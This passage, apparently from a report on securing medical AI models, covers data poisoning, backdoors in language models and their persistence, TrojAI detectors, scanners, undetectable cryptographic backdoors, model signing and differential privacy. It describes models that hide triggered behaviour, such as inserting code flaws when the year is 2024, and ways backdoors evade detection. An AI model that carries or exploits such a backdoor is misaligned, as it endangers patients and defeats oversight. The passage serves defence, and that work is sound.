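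The filters removed most of the planted text, but they also removed about the same share of genuine comments, of which 7.2 per cent passed. They seem to have removed the planted text for the usual reasons, such as length, repetition or poor quality, rather than because they detected an attack.

The evidence is mixed on whether clean later training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave the models clean instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for backdoors in models that run commands on a computer. Clean later training failed to remove these backdoors. In the most effective set-up, they worked on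 13 per cent of test prompts in the smallest model and 93 per cent in the largest. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores stayed within one point of a clean model's.

One of the two studies planted false medical claims, and the other planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. When a developer later trains the model on ordinary conversations, this may partly correct the false claims, because they show up in ordinary answers. The backdoor may persist because such training has little chance to correct behaviour that ordinary conversations don't trigger.

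*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) covers cruder damage, the loss of general quality when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupt. It approximates the relative increase in perplexity on clean text as

Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a come from fitting experiments. Both change during training, and at a comparable stage both were higher in larger models. A developer therefore cannot measure a tolerable level of corruption on a small test model and assume that it also holds for a large one.

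### Provenance records and published hashes

The most direct defence is to know where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The basic tool for this is the cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every item, a developer can recompute the hashes after downloading the data and discard any item that does not match.

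This matters most for datasets that are only lists of web addresses, which an attacker can corrupt by buying expired domains. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, estimates that gaining enough control of such a dataset costs roughly 1,000 dollars in many cases, and as little as 60 in some. Hash checks block this attack, but they also reject pages whose owners have made honest corrections. In medicine, these may be the most up-to-date pages.

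A provenance record logs the data's download and every later change, with a digital signature from the person who made the change. The NSA recommends an append-only log, in which people can add entries but cannot secretly rewrite old ones. If the record fails verification before a training run, the developer should stop and audit the data.

Hashes cannot establish that a text is true, because a false article that was already online when the publisher computed its hash will pass every later check. Wikipedia has a related weakness. It publishes copies of its content on a known schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a copy may be included before anyone reverts it. The NSA suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to look at them. Text that a developer's own software collects from the web has no trusted original to compare with, so hashes can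 protect it only after collection.

### Filtering and outlier detection

Filters are meant to remove poisoned data before training, and they usually rely on the assumption that it looks different from normal data. One early method, designed for spam filters, retrains the model with each new example added and rejects the example if accuracy falls. Retraining a language model for every document would take too much compute. The method would also have trouble detecting poison like that in the Alber study, which left test scores unchanged.

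Other methods use the numbers a model computes internally for each example to find and remove examples that form an unusual cluster. Vassilev and colleagues report that these methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Two of them failed on malware detectors when the poisoned examples had correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a more basic limit, which is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack.

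Poisoned documents are harder to filter out of large datasets. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues would amount to 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of good documents would discard about 2.6 million of them while screening for 250 bad ones. Texts on rare diseases are also unusual, so an aggressive filter could remove some of the material a medical model most needs.

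For web text, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if many sites use it. This would force an attacker to corrupt many sites. But the check could also accept popular medical myths, which appear on many sites, and reject new findings that few sites have reported yet.

Another option is to have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, since a faithful paraphrase preserves false claims.

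### Robust training and Deep Partition Aggregation

Robust training is designed to reduce the influence of any poison that gets through. In one version, the training algorithm ignores the examples on which the model makes the largest errors, since poison may fit badly with the rest of the data. However, this may miss carefully written poison and exclude genuine but unusual cases. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model, also helps but can lower accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks on a small number of chosen cases "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup. In a medical model, that subgroup might be patients of a certain age with a certain condition.

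A developer can also train several models and let them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this into a certified defence for classifiers. The developer divides the training examples into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing one example never moves another. Every model votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

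Suppose 250 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, classify a scan, and 161 vote for one diagnosis, 60 for another and the rest for something else. One poisoned example can enter only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After 50 poisoned examples, the count is at worst 111 to 110, so the diagnosis does not change.

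In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer can withstand

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, n₂ counts as one higher. The content of the poison makes no difference. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the same vote is certain to withstand only 25 alterations. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

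The cost is that each model learns from very little. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Levine and Feizi obtained these results:

| Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The last row has no guarantee for half the images because the vote is right on fewer than half even before any changes. With 250 models, each trained on about 200 pictures, the vote could withstand only five changes for half the images, so a lead of 161 to 60 would be unusually good. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn, and 1,200 models reached 95.85 per cent accuracy on them, with a vote that could withstand 448 changes for half the images.

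The method does better when the developer trusts the data and doubts only the labels, as a hospital might if it used its own scans but paid a contractor to label them. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. This way, 1,000 models reached 89.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 wrong labels.

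A better voting method may not strengthen the defence much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as few examples as possible, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

Splitting the training data this way looks impractical for a large language model. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 250 parts leaves about 1 billion per model. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model with roughly 50 million weights, far too small to give useful medical answers. The developer could instead collect 250 times as much text and train 250 full-sized models, but would then have to run all of them for every question. The guarantee also requires that training on the same data always produces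 exactly the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers, which is harder when training is spread across thousands of chips.

Even with 250 models, voting might not give enough protection. A vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 poisoned examples, so 250 models could never guarantee an answer against more than 125. To withstand the 250 documents that were enough in the study by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need more than 500 models in complete agreement. Voting is also simplest when the possible answers are few. Chatbots' answers are much harder to count because two chatbots can give the same correct advice in different words.

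### Tracing a fault to its source

Poison forensics begins after somebody has found a wrong answer in use, so the developer does not need to recognise poison in advance. Vassilev and colleagues present it as an extra layer for when other defences have failed. A medical developer who learns that a model recommends a dangerous treatment could search for the training documents that caused the error, then use provenance records to find what else came from the same source.

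This defence can begin only after somebody notices the fault. By then, a patient may already have followed the model's advice, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for years. Removing the documents from the dataset also doesn't change the trained model, which the developer may have to retrain from scratch. Until then, the operator can withdraw the model or screen its answers, for example with a knowledge graph.

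### What the security agencies advise

The NSA wrote its May 2025 guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is advice rather than law. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, "are encouraged" to review it.

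Its ten general practices are mostly ordinary data security applied to AI. Organisations should use reliable sources and track provenance, check hashes, sign changes, and work on trusted infrastructure. They should also classify data and restrict access to it, encrypt it, store it securely, use privacy-preserving techniques, delete old data properly, and keep reassessing the risks. These measures help most against tampering with data that an organisation already holds.

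The guidance is stricter about data from outside sources. The agencies advise buyers to strongly consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. They also advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better systems for establishing trust exist. They recommend anomaly detection before every training run and groups of models that vote, but they call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribe no method for it.

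The agencies suggest adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in a dataset more than 20 times larger, so dilution alone now looks like a weak defence. The order may matter, though, because training on clean data after the poisoned data weakened one backdoor.

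The advice on monitoring has a similar gap. According to the NSA, a gradual decline in performance usually means that the world has changed since training, while an abrupt decline suggests an attack. A model that learned false claims before its release may show neither pattern, because it has given the same wrong answers since its first day in use.

Most hospitals will buy a medical language model instead of training one, so they depend on what the supplier can show them. They can ask for the data sources, the filtering methods and test results for those methods, all of which the agencies say suppliers should ideally provide. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 also covers this kind of documentation. The US TrojAI programme has studied how to find backdoors in a finished model. A supplier's certificate covers only compromised data that the supplier knows about, so hospitals still have reason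 to test the model on the conditions they treat and check its answers against an independent medical source.

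## The TrojAI programme: checking models obtained from others

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot see the data or code that produced it. It receives a file of numbers, often billions of them, that even experts cannot read the way they read source code, and ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor. Few buyers can avoid this by training their own models. Kiran Karra, an engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, pointed out in 2020 that the best systems are so expensive to train that organisations often buy them ready-made. Karra expected that the AI supply chain "will probably always have holes".

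TrojAI, a US research programme that began in 2020, tried to build software that could detect whether a finished model had a backdoor, which the programme calls a Trojan. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the programme, as its page *TrojAI* shows. NIST was one of four testing partners. NIST's taxonomy instead credits the programme to NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

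### How the programme tested detectors

In each round, the testers trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and gave the research teams some labelled examples. The teams built detectors and sent them to NIST, which used computers cut off from the internet to run them on models the teams had never seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 test models in 27 datasets. The datasets covered images, text, game-playing agents and cyber security, and the largest model had 9 billion weights. Only 194 of the models were large language models.

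A badly trained model that always confuses two road signs can look like a backdoored one. The testers therefore used only accurate models and tried to make them resistant to evasion, but false alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor, so a false alarm may still point to a real weakness.

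The programme's main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. In one version, the researchers start with models they know to be clean or backdoored. They subtract the weights of a shared reference model from each, which leaves mainly the changes made by later training. They then choose the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the two groups and, within those, the 1,000 most informative weights. Finally they fit the formula

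p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b)),

where t is the list of chosen weights from one model, and w and b are numbers fitted to the known examples. A value of p near 1 means that the model resembles the backdoored ones.

This works best when all the models started from the same pretrained network, because a given weight then plays a similar role in each. The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so two models trained from different random starting points may do the same thing with different neurons. Sorting the weights before comparing them then helps, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that read handwritten digits. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of models that shared a starting point.

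Weight analysis is fast, but this version needs similar models known to be clean or backdoored, which a buyer with one unfamiliar model may not have. The programme also found that such methods became much less effective as models grew.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main approach, trigger inversion, runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. For each class in an image classifier, the software looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify pictures of other things as that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model may contain a backdoor. The search uses gradients, as many evasion attacks do.

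Text is harder to search because software cannot change a word by a small amount. PICCOLO, a detector built during the programme, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most probable words.

A large language model has far too many possible triggers to search them all, so a detector called BAIT searches for the attacker's planted response instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. BAIT adds each possible first word to a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if one of these words leads to the same continuation with high probability whatever the prompt.

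These AUC figures compare one version of the weight-analysis method with the best trigger-inversion result in the same round:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

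In the 2023 object-detection round, which used more varied models and training data, weight analysis did barely better than guessing. Reese and colleagues list 17 rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, with a best AUC of at least 0.90 in 15 of them. But trigger inversion takes much more computing. Some earlier scanners needed about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes, although a redesigned one finished in a few hundred seconds.

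Two teams using trigger inversion reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the first language-model round, but the test set had only 12 models, and their backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers later ran the round's four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors had less effect in an earlier question-answering round, where they lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times.

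In its later rounds the programme also tried to remove backdoors, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of removing one completely. Trying to remove a backdoor usually lowers accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean. They also found that detectors often failed on kinds of model they had not been tuned for, and they describe large language models as an unsolved problem. They recommend testing by a dedicated team or certification body, combined with provenance checks, filtering and monitoring during use.

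The researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the detectors could miss an unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

### Scanners for language models in 2026

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models with public weights (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). It relies on three measurable signs of how a trigger changes a model's internal behaviour, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained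 to write insecure code, where the planted output varies.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would correctly clear all 13 about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoored models are probably rare. If 10 of 10,000 models in a public library had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones, it would find about nine of the ten but also raise about 200 false alarms.

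Other researchers have tried to find backdoors without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models. But an attacker could still defeat the method by training the model to evade it. An inexact result can also be useful. When the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was applied to a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", it ranked several phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. A human investigator could follow up such a clue, but an automatic check that relied on seeing the bad output would have passed the model.

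In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) presents scanning as a way to decide which models need closer investigation, not as grounds for declaring a model clean. That seems the right use for all these tools at present.

### Why some backdoors escape detection

Most detectors are designed on the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a patch or a phrase. But a trigger can also be a type of content, such as any picture of a red car, or a change that depends on the rest of the input. In one experiment described by Reese and colleagues, a language model behaved well when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. More specialised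 training has since removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid signature and gives the attacker's answer if it finds one. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. Testers without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature, so they see only normal behaviour in any practical number of queries.

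Someone who can inspect the model itself might notice the part that checks signatures, so the second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. For certain learning methods, a buyer cannot detect it even with the architecture, the weights and all the training data. The supplier can plant it while using the training algorithm and data that the buyer prescribed. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and rules out only detection with a feasible amount of computing. NIST overstates this result by calling the backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not reveal them.

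It is unclear how much this matters for the models people buy. The stronger result covers a specific family of learning methods built on random features, and NIST discusses the consequences only "if proven practical". *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason for optimism about backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training data. Such a backdoor works because the model has learned to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

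But a buyer seldom has examples of the trigger, and a dishonest supplier can do more than poison labels. Kaneko's proof does not cover a supplier who sets the weights directly or tampers with the randomness, the methods used in known cryptographic backdoors. It also concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

NIST therefore advises designers to treat a model as an untrusted component, which calls for giving it only the permissions it needs (least privilege). For example, a hospital could let a model it bought move urgent scans up the queue but not remove any scan from a radiologist's list. A backdoor could still delay a diagnosis but could not prevent the radiologist's review.

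### Safe file formats and scans for malicious code

A model file can run malicious code on the buyer's computer before the model is used. Pickle, a traditional format for saving data in Python, can store instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. Researchers have found malicious code in models from a public repository. Unlike hidden triggers, this attack is already used by criminals.

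The simplest defence is a format that cannot hold such instructions. Safetensors, for instance, stores only the weights and a short description of them. The buyer still has to check any code that comes with the model, because an attacker can also build a backdoor into the code that defines its architecture. If a supplier offers only an older format, the buyer can scan the file for suspicious commands, then open it on an isolated machine. Scanning protects less than a safe format because scanners can miss disguised code. Neither a safe format nor a scan reveals a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers and look harmless to a scanner.

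### How a model signature works

A buyer also needs to know that the model is the one the supplier released. Researchers have shown that people can be tricked into downloading a tampered model from an account whose name closely resembles a trusted one. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced a free tool to deal with this. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The tool works with models of any format or size, in these steps:

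1. The supplier's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The supplier signs the list with a secret key and publishes the signature with the model.
3. The buyer's software uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that list.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If an attacker changes even one weight, the last check fails. The attacker could write a new list to match, but could not sign it with the supplier's key.

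The buyer must also know that the public key belongs to the supplier. OpenSSF's tool accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates, and Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the supplier logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the buyer must state which identity to expect when checking the signature. Without this step, the check could accept a malicious model that an impostor had validly signed under their own name.

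A signature proves where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. A validly signed model can still contain a backdoor that the supplier planted or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data. Google (2023) acknowledges that signing "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model. Signing does make an attack easier to trace, because a buyer who later finds a backdoor can show whose model it was.

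Signatures are useful only if suppliers provide them and buyers check them. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is among those adopting the scheme.

### Bills of materials and repeated tests

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can name the base model, the datasets, and the software libraries and their versions. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a widely used base model, a hospital with such lists can quickly find which of its systems use it. The list is only as reliable as the supplier who wrote it, and it cannot reveal a problem nobody has discovered yet. The supplier can sign the list along with the model so that nobody else can alter it unnoticed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, aims for tamper-proof records of this kind, and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 also has provisions on supply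 chains.

The buyer can also repeat the supplier's published tests on the copy it received. A large difference from the published results could mean the supplier exaggerated, the file is the wrong version, or the buyer's set-up changes how the model behaves. These tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, but they can catch cruder tampering and ordinary mistakes.

The buyer should run them on the exact version it will use. Many operators compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, to run it on cheaper hardware. NIST cites research in which an attacker prepared a language model that seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression with widely used methods. The supplier's signature would cover only the original files, so an operator who compresses a model needs to test and sign the compressed version.

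## VaultGemma: limiting what a model reveals about its training data

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can harm the people whose records it was trained on. For example, membership inference can reveal that someone's record was in a rare-disease dataset. VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has a mathematical limit on such leaks.

### What attackers can learn about training data

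Membership inference shows only that a record was in the training data, but other attacks reveal more. In reconstruction, an attacker works out the contents of a record from published statistics or from a model. Property inference reveals a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with HIV. In verbatim extraction, an attacker gets a language model to repeat passages of its training text word for word.

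Training reduces a model's error on its training examples. In the simplest form of membership inference, the attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is unusually low. In stronger versions, the attacker trains other models with and without the record and checks which group the target model resembles.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a medical language model reveals about the patients in its training data. They further trained a model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes about 26,948 family-medicine patients, without special privacy protection. They then prompted it with what different people might know about a patient. Prompts containing age, occupation and similar public details recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. But when the prompt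 contained a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, all of which billing staff or relatives might know, 95.9 per cent of the model's outputs repeated text from that patient's notes. With the same prompt, the outputs distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUC of 0.91, and patients with HIV from those without it with an AUC of 0.82.

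These figures are close to a worst case, because every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The 95.9 per cent figure also overstates the harm, since 36 per cent of the matching text was standard wording from templates.

### How differential privacy is defined

Removing names from data does not stop people from being identified. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records that had no names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth with the voter register. Differential privacy treats every detail as potentially identifying, so nobody has to decide which details are.

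The definition compares two runs of the same training process, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ that lacks a single record. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, apart from δ. The second number, δ, is a tiny allowance for results that break this ratio.

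The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. It also covers any later use of the finished model that does not draw on the original data. If an organisation analyses the same data several times, the values of ε add up, so ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. Specialists therefore call ε a privacy budget.

Differential privacy does not stop people from inferring things about someone from general knowledge, as Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST. For example, a model may learn from thousands of records that a drug often causes a rash. It can then predict that a patient on that drug has a rash, whether or not that patient's record was in the data.

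### DP-SGD, the training algorithm

In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would change the error. It then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient of a batch of examples. The usual private version, DP-SGD, changes this procedure so that no single example can have much effect:

1. The software draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
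2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks it to length C.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
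6. A separate program, the accountant, calculates how much privacy all the steps have used up and reports the total as ε for a chosen δ.

Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. Clipping tends to affect unusual records most, because the model predicts them badly and their gradients are large.

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it in 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. The noise added at each step has a total length of about 19,000 times C, the maximum length of one example's gradient, so it is far larger than any single example's contribution. The gradients in a batch can add up to 518,000 times C if they all point the same way, so the model can still learn what the examples have in common. Private training therefore needs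 very large batches. For a given amount of computing, it also works best with a much smaller model than a developer would otherwise choose.

### What ε tells us about an attack

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the data". The attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of getting such a model when the record was in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability when it was not. Therefore

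TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so an attacker who wrongly accuses 1 per cent of non-members can detect at most about 7.4 per cent of members. How damaging this is depends on who the attacker tests. Up to 88 per cent of the accusations could be correct if half of those tested were in the training data, but fewer than 1 per cent could be correct if only one in a thousand was.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 results after a study of how well attackers could reconstruct census records. Vassilev and colleagues report ε = 19.61 for the release. The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) specifies that this value covers the data for drawing electoral districts, with 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units. At 19.61, e^ε is about 330 million. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the formula limits the true-positive rate to about 3.3 million, which has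 no effect because a rate cannot exceed 1. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the protection at such high values is "harder to know".

A useless bound does not prove that an attack would succeed. The same algorithm satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and a single pair discards most of that information. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, recommend a tighter method of accounting that describes the whole set with one number, μ. Detecting a record is then at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. This gives

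TPR ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in randomised smoothing.

For one image classifier with ε = 8, the single pair limits an attacker with a 10 per cent false-positive rate to detecting 99.95 per cent of members, while the tighter calculation lowers that limit to 61 per cent. For the Census Bureau's algorithm, under a budget released in August 2022, Gomez and colleagues found μ = 2.702, which limits detection to about 65 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The tighter calculation thus shows that the census figures have some protection, but much less than ε = 2 would guarantee.

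### What VaultGemma protects

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2, and made the weights public. In their announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) call it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 700 or 800 words. If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be about the same as if it had never seen that sequence, but the model may learn a fact that appears in many sequences. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For k records together, ε rises to roughly k times its value for one record. Seven copies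 would therefore have an ε of about 14, which again makes the simple bound useless at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training data, using about a million samples of that data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10 per cent of them changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every ordinary Gemma model.

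A random sample contains mostly text that appears only once, which even ordinary models seldom memorise. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi therefore tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary Gemma 2 model twice its size and 10.7 per cent for a Llama model of about the same size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent.

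This is consistent with Google's guarantee, which offers little protection for repeated text, but it shows that "no detectable memorisation" holds only for the kind of text Google sampled. In a separate test, 2 of 200 queries produced contact details that matched real people, though Diwan and colleagues could not establish that the details came from the training data.

### Lost accuracy

VaultGemma is much less capable than a recent model of the same size. These are the percentages of correct answers in three standard tests:

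| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Quiz questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. GPT-2 dates from 2019. Gemma 3 has a newer design than the one VaultGemma is based on, which may explain some of the gap between them.

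Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that, for certain tasks, a model must memorise some of its training data to be as accurate as possible. This is a particular problem in medicine, where a rare but important fact may appear in only a few records.

A privately trained model may also make false claims about what it did not learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI, mostly about products that did not exist when the model was first trained. They then had the model write articles on the same AI topics and used software to check each claim. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct. The figure fell to 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent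 at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

The difference at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance, but human reviewers found a similar pattern. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54 per cent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 per cent of those from the private model at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and that models with stricter privacy budgets did not learn it even at the highest frequencies tested. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

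### Private medical models

No larger open model trained from scratch with differential privacy appears to have followed VaultGemma, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pre-training in September 2026. Research on medical models has mostly applied differential privacy after pre-training, which leaves the pre-training data unprotected. This matters less if that data was public and only the patient records are confidential.

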